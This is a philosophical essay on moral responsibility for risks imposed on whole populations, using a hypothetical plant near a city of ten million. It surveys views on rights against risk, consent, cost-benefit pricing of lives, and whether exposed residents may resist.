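# Responsibility for risks imposed on whole populations, and whether those exposed may resist

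## What it means to impose a risk on a population

Imposed mass risk is a chance of serious harm that some people create for a large population without asking each member for consent. A nuclear power station creates one for the towns downwind, and a dam creates one for the valley below. Industries whose emissions warm the climate also create one, and many people would now say the same of companies that develop advanced AI. Those who run such activities seldom want anyone to be hurt, and in most years perhaps nobody will be. The people exposed still live with a danger they did not choose, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much that matters and what it entitles those people to do.

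Placani and Broadhead's *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations* lists several technical meanings of "risk": an unwanted event that may or may not occur, its cause, its probability, or the average loss expected from it. All of them combine something undesirable with a lack of knowledge about whether it will happen. Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, uses "risk imposition" for any case in which one person subjects another to a risk, intentionally or inadvertently. The paper is mainly about pure risk, which is risk considered apart from any injury, fear or disruption it leads to. A driver who speeds through a village every night but never hits or frightens anyone imposes a pure risk on the villagers.

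### A plant with ten million neighbours

Suppose a plant near a city of 10 million people could pose either of two kinds of risk. In version A, each resident faces a separate 1 in 100,000 chance each year of dying from the plant's operation, for example because a steady emission causes a fatal illness in a few people. In version B, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a single accident that would kill everyone. Version B is a shared-fate risk, meaning that one event harms either everybody or nobody.

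| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Each resident's yearly chance of death | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths in a typical year | usually between 80 and 120 | none |
| Chance of a year without deaths | practically zero | 99.999% |
| Fifty years of operation | about 5,000 deaths | a 1 in 2,000 chance that everyone dies |

Each resident faces the same probability of death in both versions, and the expected number of deaths is also the same. The versions differ in how the deaths are correlated. In version A, the operator can be almost certain before the year begins that its work will kill around 100 people, although nobody can say who they will be. In version B, it can be almost as confident that nobody will die.

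Economists would call version B more catastrophic. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call one risk more catastrophic than another when both have the same expected number of deaths but the first has a wider spread around it. Someone who prefers version A is then averse to catastrophe, and someone who prefers version B accepts it. In most of the surveys they reviewed, respondents leaned towards acceptance. When Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse. A study of power generation by Itaoka and colleagues suggested aversion instead. When faced with a possible nuclear accident, respondents attended to the size of the loss and not to its probability.

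These surveys are weak evidence about the plant, because the choices were hypothetical and most concerned fewer than 1,000 lives, whereas version B would empty a city. One study, by Rheinberger, does bear on responsibility. Respondents said that a planner should answer for repeated small accidents, but they attributed rare large ones to chance. Chance would be a poor excuse for the operator in version B, who chose to run the plant knowing the risk.

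Physicists assessed a real example of this kind of risk when they asked whether a particle collider could set off a process that would destroy the Earth. One group put an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the probability. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, observed that most people are untroubled by a personal risk of that size, which is comparable to an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. With about six billion people then alive, however, the same bound allowed for up to about 120 expected deaths. Kent reasoned from ordinary risk aversion that losing many lives at once is at least as bad for society as losing the same number one at a time. A global risk would then be negligible only if the expected deaths were considerably fewer than one, and neither version of the plant comes close to meeting that standard.

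Rheinberger and Treich describe two kinds of risk criteria that regulators can use. Individual risk criteria cap the chance of death that any one person may bear, and societal risk criteria cap how often accidents of a given size may happen. A regulator who applies only an individual cap has to treat versions A and B alike. With a societal cap, she can distinguish between them. She can also set that cap so that the tolerable frequency falls faster than the death toll rises, which counts heavily against version B.

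Both versions spread the danger equally among the residents, which can make the total harm harder to predict. Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that, when individual risks are independent, any policy that spreads them more evenly also makes the total number of deaths less predictable. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, give the example of three buildings in an earthquake zone. A planner who fully protects two of them and leaves the third unprotected knows that exactly one will collapse. If she instead gives each a two-thirds chance of standing, the expected loss is still one building, but the total may be anything from none to three. The chance that all three collapse is 1 in 27 if they fail independently and 1 in 3 if they stand or fall together. Versions A and B differ in the same way, with 10 million people in place of three buildings. Planners often do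 not know how closely such failures are linked, and Blanchet and colleagues prove that a more equal allocation leaves them more uncertain about the total.

The operator could check the figure of 1 in 100,000 against the city's death records in version A, but not in version B, where the accident has never happened. Placani and Broadhead explain that a probability, understood as a frequency, requires a long series of similar events, and that experts rely on judgement when there is too little data. Decision theorists therefore use "risk" only when the probabilities are known, and "uncertainty" when they are unknown or not known precisely enough. The example stipulates the number, but the estimate for a real plant like the one in version B would be disputed, and part of the quarrel between the operator and residents would be about whose estimate to use.

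### Doing, enabling and allowing harm

The operator runs the plant, a supplier sold the operator a key part, and a regulator lets the plant run. All three have a role in the danger the plant poses, and philosophers describe their different roles by distinguishing between doing harm, enabling it, and allowing it.

In *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland use three cases to define doing, allowing and enabling harm. Sue does harm if she pushes a cart at the top of a hill and it rolls down and injures Bill. She allows harm if the cart is already rolling and she could put a rock in its path but doesn't. She enables harm if the cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it and she takes the rock away. Woollard (2019) sets out and criticises their account in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*.

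Barry and Øverland sort the cases by whether Sue's part in the injury consists in something she did, and whether an unbroken causal process runs from that act to Bill. Both are true when Sue pushes the cart, and neither is true when she stays back. When she removes the rock, she has acted, but no process runs from her through the cart to Bill. People readily agree about the first two cases but disagree about the rock. They are much more inclined to say that Sue does harm by removing it if she knows that Bill will be badly injured and she could easily have left it alone.

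Enabling also includes supplying the means of harm. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry (2019) gives the example of a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which uses them to terrorise its people. The seller contributes to the harm, and Barry considers knowingly giving others the means to do harm a particularly problematic way of contributing.

Philosophers disagree about whether enabling harm deserves a category of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Philippa Foot counted starting or sustaining a harmful sequence as doing harm, and removing a barrier to it or failing to step in as allowing harm. Woollard agrees that enabling is a kind of allowing, but thinks removing a barrier can also be doing harm, depending on who has a claim to the barrier. In her example, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped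 on a slope, and a parked car would stop it. If Bob drives the car away, he does harm if it is Victor's but only enables harm if it is his own.

The operator fairly clearly does harm if its emissions or an explosion at its plant kill residents, because an unbroken process leads from its work to their deaths. The supplier enables that harm, and does so knowingly if it understood what the part was for. The regulator is harder to classify. An inspector who fails to visit the plant allows whatever harm follows. An official who waives a safety rule that had kept the plant shut removes a barrier. Woollard's point applies to this case, because if the residents have a claim to the rule's protection, the waiver begins to resemble doing harm. These differences matter in practice because many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

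Whether someone does harm or merely allows it does not depend on how likely the harm was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a poisoner whose small doses had a 20% chance of failing; if the victim dies, the poisoner has killed her. Conversely, the only person able to water a houseplant can guarantee its death by doing nothing, yet only allows it to die. So the operator in version B could not say after a disaster that it had merely allowed something unlikely. In almost every year, though, no harm occurs in version B. There is only the risk, and doing, enabling and allowing then refer to creating that risk, supplying the means for it and leaving it in place.

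### Permissibility, responsibility, blame and defence

Even when we know who did what, four questions remain: whether it is permissible to impose the risk, who is responsible for it, whether that person is to blame, and what others may do to stop it. People arguing about dangerous industries often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another, as when someone infers from an operator's good faith that nobody may interfere with the plant.

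Oberdiek points out that before asking when a risk is unjustified, we have to ask why exposing people to it needs a justification at all, since the harm may never happen. He also separates assessing what people do from assessing their reasoning, a distinction he credits to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Permissibility concerns the act, so an operator may despise the residents and still run a plant that is safe enough to be permissible.

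Placani and Broadhead start from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account of the several senses of responsibility. A person can be responsible as a cause, as the holder of a role, as someone with the capacity to reason and control her conduct, or as someone liable to punishment or to pay compensation. Someone can easily be responsible in one sense but not another. If Julia breaks a window because James pushed her into it, she is a cause of the damage but is not at fault. The night manager of a supermarket is responsible for unstocked shelves even if a careless clerk dropped the goods. The regulator's responsibility for the plant is also largely role-based, and it exists before anything has gone wrong. The operator and the supplier are likely to be companies, which raises a long-running dispute about whether a group can be responsible in its own right or only through its members.

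On most accounts, a person who causes harm is blameworthy only if she did wrong, had control over what she did, and knew or was in a position to know what she was doing. In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, Bazargan (2016) uses the term "minimally responsible threateners" for people who do not meet all these conditions but still bear some responsibility for a wrongful threat. They include people who had good reason to believe, mistakenly, that a risky activity would not cause a wrongful harm. If the plant's operator relied on a careful safety study that missed a flaw in the steel which no test of the day could detect, the operator would be responsible for endangering the city but would deserve little or no blame.

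An act that needs less justification than another can be just as blameworthy when it has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Warren Quinn's example of the police, who may enter a home on grounds that would not excuse an ordinary citizen. The right against entry by the police is therefore easier to override, but an unjustified break-in by them is at least as bad as one by a burglar. Similarly, a regulator that merely allows a danger may need less justification than the operator does, and may be just as blameworthy if it has none.

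What others may do to stop the danger is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) treats defensive harm as an exception to the general ban on harming people and distinguishes two grounds for it. A person may be liable to the harm, meaning that she has lost her right against it and harming her in defence does not wrong her. Or the harm may be the lesser evil, where she keeps her right but overriding it prevents something far worse. Bazargan's cases show why blame alone cannot settle the question. If the operator with the flawed steel is about to cause a disaster, the residents need protection as much as they would from a reckless operator.

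### What the residents might do

Resistance is any action by exposed people to stop or hinder a risk. Residents can resist lawfully by petitioning, suing the operator, speaking at a licensing hearing or marching through the city with a permit. They can also resist through civil disobedience, which is most widely defined as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or government policies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* takes this definition from John Rawls. Those who practise civil disobedience usually accept the legal consequences to show their respect for law in general. A sit-in at the plant's gates, announced in advance and ending in arrests, would be a standard case.

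The same entry places civil disobedience between legal protest and a range of other acts: conscientious refusal, uncivil disobedience, militant protest, organised forcible resistance and, at the far end, revolution. An engineer who declines on principle to work on the reactor is engaging in conscientious refusal. Residents who disable a pump at night and hide their names are engaging in uncivil disobedience, and those who seize the control room are using force.

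Acts at the same point on this scale can work in different ways. A morning's sit-in appeals to the public and officials, and fails if nobody listens. A blockade that keeps fuel out for a month reduces the danger even if it persuades no one. Sabotage also works directly, but in version B a clumsy saboteur might cause the accident she wants to prevent. Residents who use force against people need one of the grounds for defensive harm for each person they harm, whether an executive of the operator, a guard, a salesman at the supplier or an official who signed the licence.

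Plants like this one raise two large disputes. The first is over what makes the risk wrong, if it is wrong. Residents in version A can point to about 100 deaths a year, but residents in version B will very probably never have a death to point to, so their complaint has to rest on the exposure itself, on their lack of consent or on the scale of what they could lose. Someone who thinks the plant's benefits are worth 100 expected deaths a year may think these residents have no complaint at all. The second dispute is over whether the residents must keep to lawful protest or may break the law openly or stop the plant by force, and against whom they may act. This is harder to settle in version B, because residents who wait for the accident to begin will be too late to defend themselves.

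## The view that imposing a serious risk without consent wrongs people

Many moral philosophers think that each resident in version B, where a single accident would kill everyone, has a right not to be put in serious danger without her consent. On this view, the residents could complain even if the accident never happens. Because each resident holds the right individually, the operator could not answer her simply by showing that the city as a whole gains more from the plant than it stands to lose.

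In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) calls rights of this kind "claims" and explains them by what they require of other people. If Ann has a claim that Bill not do something, Bill needs a good reason to do it without first asking her to release him from the claim, and he normally owes her compensation for any loss he causes. Thomson considers claims against bodily intrusion fundamental, because other claims would be worth little without them. If a man owned a pair of shoes but had no claim against assault, a neighbour could wring his neck until he handed them over.

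She also thinks that we have a claim not to be caused harm, even by a freak accident that nobody could have foreseen, but no claim to be saved. She imagines that someone leaves a baby on her own doorstep on a cold night and she finds it dead in the morning. She would feel terrible for years and think she ought to have taken it in, but she would not have infringed any claim of the baby's. Likewise, residents who die from the plant's emissions had a claim against the operator, but not against a stranger who could have shut a valve and didn't.

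### Why doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, observed that most of us allow people in distant countries to starve. She thought there was surely something wrong with us for doing so, but that sending them poisoned food would be morally different. She explained the difference by distinguishing negative duties, such as the duty not to kill or rob, from positive duties to bring aid. The driver of a runaway tram may steer away from five people towards one, because he will injure somebody whatever he does and should injure as few as he can. A judge may not execute an innocent man to stop rioters from killing five hostages, because he would be inflicting an injury to bring aid, and the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to aid.

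One of Foot's cases closely resembles version A. A hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom the staff cannot move. His death would be purely a side effect, but Foot still thought the hospital must not make the gas. A plant whose electricity kept 500 people alive each year while its emissions killed 100 would have the same ratio of lives saved to lives lost, and Foot's reasoning counts against running it. The operator could not defend itself by saying that it never aimed at anyone's death, since merchants who knowingly sell poisonous cooking oil could say the same, and law and morality treat them as murderers.

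Foot left open whether numbers could ever justify an injury. She also thought it acceptable to raise a country's level of education even if statistics predict more suicides as a result, so she did not regard every foreseeable death as an injury that somebody inflicts. The plant seems closer to the hospital case than to the education case, because its emissions act directly on the residents' bodies.

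These examples show that people draw the distinction, but not why they should. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) offered a reason. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, people who needed to drive along a road could run over a man trapped on it whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose. If he stood to lose more, they would have to stop, but only because his loss was greater. His refusal would make no difference in either case. Quinn concluded that the man's body would then belong to the community, which could use it however best served everyone's interests. For his body to be his, his say over it must sometimes prevail against other people's greater needs.

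Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn's argument does not explain why we should be specially protected against harmful action in particular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she pointed out that we could just as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body. That would also give people a say over something, even if the choice were arbitrary.

In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) tries to fill this gap. In her main cases, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital. In one, a boulder blocks his only road, and if he pushes it aside it will roll down the slope and kill Victor. Most people think Bob may not push it. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late. Most people think he may drive on. In both cases one man dies and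 one lives, so the outcomes do not explain the difference.

Woollard explains this by distinguishing two ways other people can intrude on what is mine. Their behaviour can affect it, as Bob's does if he sends the boulder into Victor's body. She calls this causal imposition. Or I can be required to use it to meet their needs, as Bob would be if he had to give up his life to save Victor. She calls this normative imposition. My body is not really mine if others may damage it whenever they need to, or if I must use it to serve them whenever that would do more good. I therefore need protection against both intrusions. A rule that forbids doing harm but often permits allowing it provides this protection, unlike Howard-Snyder's half-body rule.

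James Rachels and Shelly Kagan have argued against giving the distinction such weight, and even Woollard does not make the protection absolute. She thinks I may have to drive a heart-attack victim to hospital even if doing so will badly damage my car. Her argument still explains why residents might resent the plant even if it is good for the city on balance, because an operator that considers only total harms and benefits treats their bodies as a shared resource.

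### What is wrong with a risk that never leads to harm

If the plant in version B runs for fifty years without an accident, it has not affected anyone's body. Woollard's causal imposition requires an effect on something that belongs to the victim, so her argument does not by itself show that the operator wronged anybody during those years. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, defends the doctrine but counts its application to risk among its main challenges. Applying the doctrine to version B requires explaining what is wrong with a pure risk.

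Claire Finkelstein argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that the risk is itself a harm. People have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks and would rather not face a chance of injury, so anyone who imposes such a chance leaves them worse off even if no injury follows. Thomson had already rejected a similar argument. In her view, the fact that people would rather have a bruise for sure than face a small chance of death does not show that the chance of death is a harm. If someone plays Russian roulette on a man, the gun does not fire and he never finds out, Thomson cannot see what harm he has suffered.

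Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, asks when the harm of being put at risk would occur. Beth points a loaded gun at Adam, who is sitting unaware on a park bench. A lottery machine containing twenty numbered balls will fire the gun if it draws ball 13. There is no risk before she switches the machine on, and none after it draws a ball, because the outcome is then settled. Any harm from the risk must therefore occur while the balls are tumbling. But suppose a perfect predictor can tell that ball 13 will not come up. A guardian of Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to have the machine stopped, so Rowe concludes that the tumbling does not harm him.

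Rowe assumes here that real chances can exist in a world where a perfect predictor could foresee every outcome. Someone who thinks real chances rule out such a predictor can reject the argument at that step. Stefánsson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, also replies that a pure risk can be a harm if we understand objective probabilities in the right way. His example is a woman with a heart condition that could have killed her under stress, but who never experiences enough stress for that to happen and never learns of the condition. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, also defends the idea that unwanted risks can harm people, while acknowledging that it is widely unpopular.

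John Oberdiek thinks that a risk harms people by narrowing their safe options. He draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that people need enough acceptable options to run their own lives. If Beth lays a trap on a path, Adam loses the option of walking there safely, even if he never goes that way. Rowe objects that Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence available to a reasonable person. Beth might aim a revolver at Adam as he sits on a bench, reasonably believing that one of its six chambers holds a bullet, when she has loaded a blank by mistake. By Oberdiek's measure she imposes a 1 in 6 risk of death, but the bench is as safe as before, so Adam has lost no safe option.

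This objection works well against dangers that are only apparent, but a real trap does change what Adam can safely do, and so does a real reactor. Rowe would answer that the lottery-machine argument applies in those cases. Oberdiek's account also suits mass risks better than most small ones. A walker can take another path, and some residents could leave the city, but nobody can move away from a danger to the whole planet. The size of the plant's risk is a difficulty for the account, however. Every city street already carries a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of death, so it is doubtful that the plant makes a safe option unsafe.

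A risk can be condemned without showing that it is a harm. Rowe accepts that imposing a risk can be wrong, and Maheshwari (2021), in *On the harm of imposing risk of harm*, finds that harm explains the wrong of pure risks only in a narrow range of cases. In the 1990s, David McCarthy argued instead for a separate right that others not impose risks of harm on us. Thomson had already formulated this principle as the Risk Thesis, but she doubted it. In her example, a man clearing his land carelessly throws a log onto the highway, and a neighbour who walks there every morning sees it in time. The man seems to have acted wrongly. But if the reason is that he infringed the neighbour's claim against risk, he may also have infringed the claim of someone in Hong Kong, who could conceivably have changed his plans, flown in and tripped over the log.

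Thomson therefore explains why Russian roulette is wrong without appealing to a right against risk. It is wrong because it puts someone in great danger without justification. On her explanation, the operator in version B could act wrongly without infringing any claim of the residents. They could criticise the operator, as an outsider could, but could not say that it had a duty to them in particular to stop. Those who think that imposing a risk wrongs the people exposed need McCarthy's right or something like it, and must then say which risks it covers.

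### Driving, toast and the search for a threshold

Driving puts other people at some risk, and even making toast creates a tiny chance of a fire that kills a neighbour. If every risk infringes a right, and nobody may ever infringe a right, almost all ordinary activity is forbidden. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. It becomes more severe if remote consequences also count. Unruh cites an argument by William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen that a strict rule against doing harm has deeply implausible implications, because our actions can have indirect and unpredictable harmful effects far into the future.

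An obvious remedy is to limit the right to high risks, such as those above a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. But the plant imposes a risk of only 1 in 100,000 on each resident, so in version A it could kill about 100 people a year without infringing anyone's right against risk. The operator could even increase emissions until they killed nearly 10,000 a year. Each person who died would have had a claim against being harmed, if Thomson is right about harm, but before the deaths nobody could say that the operator was infringing her rights by exposing her to the risk.

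Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, retells a smaller case that McCarthy used to make the same point. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into a pond he shares with one neighbour, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure to a harmful dose. If he tips it into a river, each of a million people downstream has a 1 in a million chance. The expected number of victims is 1 for the river and 0.001 for the pond, and if the risks are independent, the river has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person. But if the threshold for infringing a right lies between the two individual risks, only using the pond infringes anyone's right, which gives the man a reason to choose the river.

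Small risks also accumulate on the same person. Suppose 1,000 separate activities each impose a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of death on every resident. Together they give each resident about a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year, and about a 39% chance over fifty years. None of the 1,000 operators imposes a risk near the threshold, so a resident has no complaint about risk against any of them. If we lower the threshold enough to cover these operators, it will begin to cover drivers as well.

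Small risks that people impose for no good reason also pose a problem. Smith imagines that someone puts one bullet into one of 100,000 revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at a stranger and pulls the trigger. With six chambers, the chance of killing him is 1 in 600,000. Almost everyone would still say that this violates the stranger's rights and that others may stop it by force. The plant exposes each resident to six times that risk every year. So if the plant is acceptable, it must be for some reason other than the low probability.

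Thomson adds that a threshold must reflect how bad the harm would be, since a 1 in 10 chance of a bruise is very different from a 1 in 10 chance of death. But someone who trips over a log might suffer a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, so there is no single harm whose probability we could compare with the threshold. This problem matters less for version B, where the accident would kill everyone, than for a plant whose accidents might range from a brief evacuation to the loss of the city.

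### Allowing some risks but not others

McCarthy keeps the right against all risks but denies that rights are absolute. If you suddenly fall ill and can survive only by taking a drug from a stranger's stockpile, taking it without permission infringes her rights but is permissible. Similarly, he thinks one may impose a risk when the reasons for doing so sufficiently outweigh the burden on the person exposed. A trivial reason may be enough for a tiny risk, because the burden is tiny, but a large risk needs a strong reason. His view also gives the right answer about the river, since it involves a million infringements and the pond involves only one.

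Smith objects that this makes rights too easy to override. It is strange to say that you infringe your neighbours' rights every morning and that your wish for toast is a good enough excuse. A further problem arises when the number of people is very large. To decide whether the plant is permissible, McCarthy has to weigh 10 million light burdens against the value of its electricity. If he adds the burdens up, he comes close to the cost-benefit calculation that rights were supposed to limit, but if he doesn't, the number of people exposed makes no difference.

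McCarthy also has to explain why making toast is so much better than playing roulette with 100,000 revolvers. Following a suggestion of Thomson's, he proposed that the roulette player intends to impose a risk and the toast-maker does not. Smith replies with the case of a man with a broken toaster who plays the game because someone has promised him a slice of toast for it. He has no wish to endanger anyone, but what he does is hardly better than what the original player does. Operators of dangerous industries usually regret the risks they create, but if Smith is right, their regret does not make those risks much easier to justify.

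In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick doubted that a theory of natural rights could find a principled cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable probabilities of harm. He suggested that society might permit a risky activity on condition that those who engage in it compensate either the people they injure or everyone they expose. But he did not think that compensation could make every act permissible. If people could commit assaults as long as they paid for them, everyone would live in fear. And someone who pays only enough to cover the victim's loss keeps all the gains from a bargain that the victim never agreed to. Nozick also thought that if society forbids an epileptic to drive for the safety of others, it must compensate the epileptic for the disadvantage.

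Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, describe two of McCarthy's rules for compensating risk. Under direct payment, a person who faces a 1 in 10 chance of losing $100 receives $10 immediately, whether or not she later suffers the loss. Under what he called the natural lottery, she is guaranteed the full $100 if she suffers the loss and receives nothing otherwise. Either way, her prospects are as good as they were before the risk was imposed. Courts mostly follow something like the natural lottery, which is simpler because they need to know only who injured whom, not how much risk everyone imposed.

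The natural lottery fails when the harm is death. Handfield and Pisciotta take McCarthy's example of a hospital visitor, Jones, whom scientists accidentally expose to radiation that slightly raises her risk of an incurable cancer. Nothing could make up for the cancer if she developed it, but she might have accepted the small risk beforehand for a reasonable sum, and the scientists could pay her that sum now. In version B, the operator would have to pay in advance, because no resident would survive the accident to collect compensation. If each resident would accept $100 a year for a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the operator would owe the city's residents $1 billion a year. This still differs from a purchase, because residents who would have refused the offer receive the money and the risk anyway.

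Another response is to limit the total risk that any one agent imposes on everyone. A careful driver's lifetime total is far below one expected death, while the plant's is 100 a year in either version, so the limit could permit driving and forbid the plant. It would also explain what is wrong with choosing the river. But the operator could evade the limit by splitting itself into 1,000 companies. It might also offset the deaths it expects to cause, for instance by paying for safer roads that save 100 people a year. Unruh treats the offsetting of risks as a hard case for the doctrine of doing and allowing, and many people would say that the plant's victims still have a complaint even if other people's lives are saved. More fundamentally, no single resident has a right concerning an agent's total risk, so anyone who relies on the limit has added a second principle to the right against risk.

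Smith keeps to individual rights but changes the meaning of "risk". On his proposal, risk depends on how much special explanation a harm would need if it occurred. If the man with 100,000 revolvers shoots the stranger, no special explanation is needed, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If making toast kills a neighbour, people will look for an explanation such as faulty wiring, a gas leak or a broken alarm. Smith holds that we have a right against actions whose harmful outcomes would be fairly normal, meaning that they would need little special explanation, however improbable they are. He does not fully justify this right, but suggests that it reflects responsibility. The man with the revolvers is fully responsible for the death he causes, whereas a death caused by making toast is due partly to circumstances beyond the toast-maker's knowledge and control.

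This separates versions A and B. In version A, a particular resident's fatal illness from the emissions would need no special explanation, so the operator infringes the rights of all 10 million. In version B, an accident would be abnormal, and investigators would look for a cracked vessel or a chain of failed safety systems, so the operator might infringe nobody's rights. That is hard to accept when the plant could destroy the city, especially if its own engineers had calculated how often such failures happen. Smith acknowledges that the answer can depend on how much the description of the action includes. If the operator is described as running a machine whose parts are known to fail at random, the plant looks more like the revolvers. He also says that anyone who wants the river to be worse in every case should stop trying to derive that result from individual rights alone. The same advice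 may apply to people who think version B is wrong mainly because of how many would die.

### Consent from 10 million people

Consent removes a claim rather than outweighing it. Thomson makes this point about trespass, where a patient who agrees to an operation no longer has a claim that the surgeon not cut her. If a resident agreed to live with the plant's risk, the operator would not wrong her by imposing it, even if the plant were objectionable for other reasons. Her agreement would count only if she knew roughly what she was agreeing to and could refuse. It is doubtful that she knows enough when experts dispute the probability of the accident, or that she can refuse when the operator has already built the plant.

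Thomson allows that people may sometimes impose a risk without asking, as when the person affected is unconscious or the delay may be fatal to her. A company that spends ten years planning a power station has neither excuse. But if it needed every resident's consent, one refusal among 10 million would stop the project. Such a veto would also stop roads, hospitals and vaccination centres, all of which put somebody at some risk. Holders of the view can reserve the veto for serious risks, but they then need a threshold for seriousness, which has proved hard to find.

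A majority vote cannot supply the consent of those who vote against. Suppose nine million residents vote for the plant and one million against. The nine million have arguably released their own claims, but they cannot release those of the other million, any more than nine patients could consent to surgery on a tenth. The vote may give the losers a reason to accept the result, because it treated them as equals and the city needs some way to decide. But accepting the result is different from agreeing to the danger, so the losers could consistently accept the vote and still demand compensation or a safer design.

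Defenders of majority rule may answer that the losers consented to the procedure. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who lives in a country and enjoys its benefits tacitly agrees to obey its government. David Hume replied that this was like saying a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. His reply is strongest where leaving is hardest. A resident with savings and a portable job may tacitly accept the plant if she stays, but a poor tenant with elderly parents nearby probably does not. When the danger covers the whole Earth, staying is no evidence of consent.

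A vote also leaves out some of the people the plant may endanger, such as children, villagers across a border and people not yet born. Parents can consent to some risks for their children, but usually for the child's own benefit and not for cheaper electricity. The villagers could vote if the city invited them. But nobody can ask people who will be born thirty years from now, so if they too will have a right against serious danger, no vote held today can waive it.

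## The view that benefits can justify an imposed risk

Cities build power stations and roads without the consent of everyone they endanger, and most people think large enough benefits can make this acceptable. Philosophers who share this view disagree about how benefits justify a risk. Some add up all the good and harm an activity does, regardless of who receives which. Others ask whether the activity could be justified to each person it endangers, considered individually. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions from the same figures for version A of the plant, where about 100 residents die each year.

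### Pricing 100 deaths

Analysts who weigh totals generally use cost-benefit analysis, in which they convert every consequence, including deaths, into money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the pricing of lives seems to have begun with a dispute in 1950 between the US Air Force and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. RAND had recommended a strategy under which many aircrew would die, but had left their deaths out of its calculations. After the Air Force objected, RAND tried to put a figure on a life but struggled to find one. Thomas Schelling, who worked there, proposed deriving it from how much money people will accept for small risks to themselves. If someone accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for $400, the corresponding value is $4 million per life.

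Suppose again that each resident would accept $100 a year for the plant's risk. The value per life is then $10 million, and the plant's 100 deaths a year count as a $1 billion loss. If its electricity is worth $3 billion a year after all other costs, the plant does $2 billion more good than harm, and someone who weighs total benefits against total harms would favor having it. But she would also have to compare it with a safer plant. A filter that cost $50 million a year and prevented 90 of the deaths would save lives valued at $900 million, so she would object to running the plant without one.

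Critics say that lives and money cannot be compared and that putting a price on a life is disrespectful. Defenders such as Cass Sunstein reply that the figure is only a technical device that helps an agency with a fixed budget save as many lives as it can. A more practical problem is that poor people accept less money for the same risk. In a city whose residents would accept $20, the value per life falls to $2 million and the same 100 deaths cost only $200 million, so an analyst looking for a site would favour the poorer city. She can correct for this by adjusting the figures for income.

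Even after adjusting for income, she still adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion after he finishes the work. Or the manager can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so anyone who minimises them must send the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because it would be unfair to expose one man to so much danger. But refusing would probably lead to about ten deaths, and many people would send him.

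### Drowning a child and watching one drown

Someone who weighs only total benefits and harms cannot treat a death that the operator causes as worse than an otherwise similar death that the regulator fails to prevent. Rachels (1975) famously argued in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* that causing a death is in itself no worse than failing to prevent one. In his example, Smith and Jones each stand to inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones enters the bathroom planning to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push him under if necessary.

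Rachels thought that Jones behaved no better than Smith, and that it would be grotesque for Jones to plead that he had only stood there. Since the cases differ only in that Smith killed and Jones let someone die, Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He suggested that we believe otherwise because the killings we hear about are mostly murders, while most of the people we hear of letting someone die are doctors acting humanely.

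Some philosophers doubt that the two men are on a par. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on doing and allowing harm, Frances Kamm thinks that if killing one of the men would bring the child back to life, we could kill Smith but not Jones. Quinn would accept that the men are equally bad, but his claim was that killing is harder to justify than letting die, and neither man has any justification.

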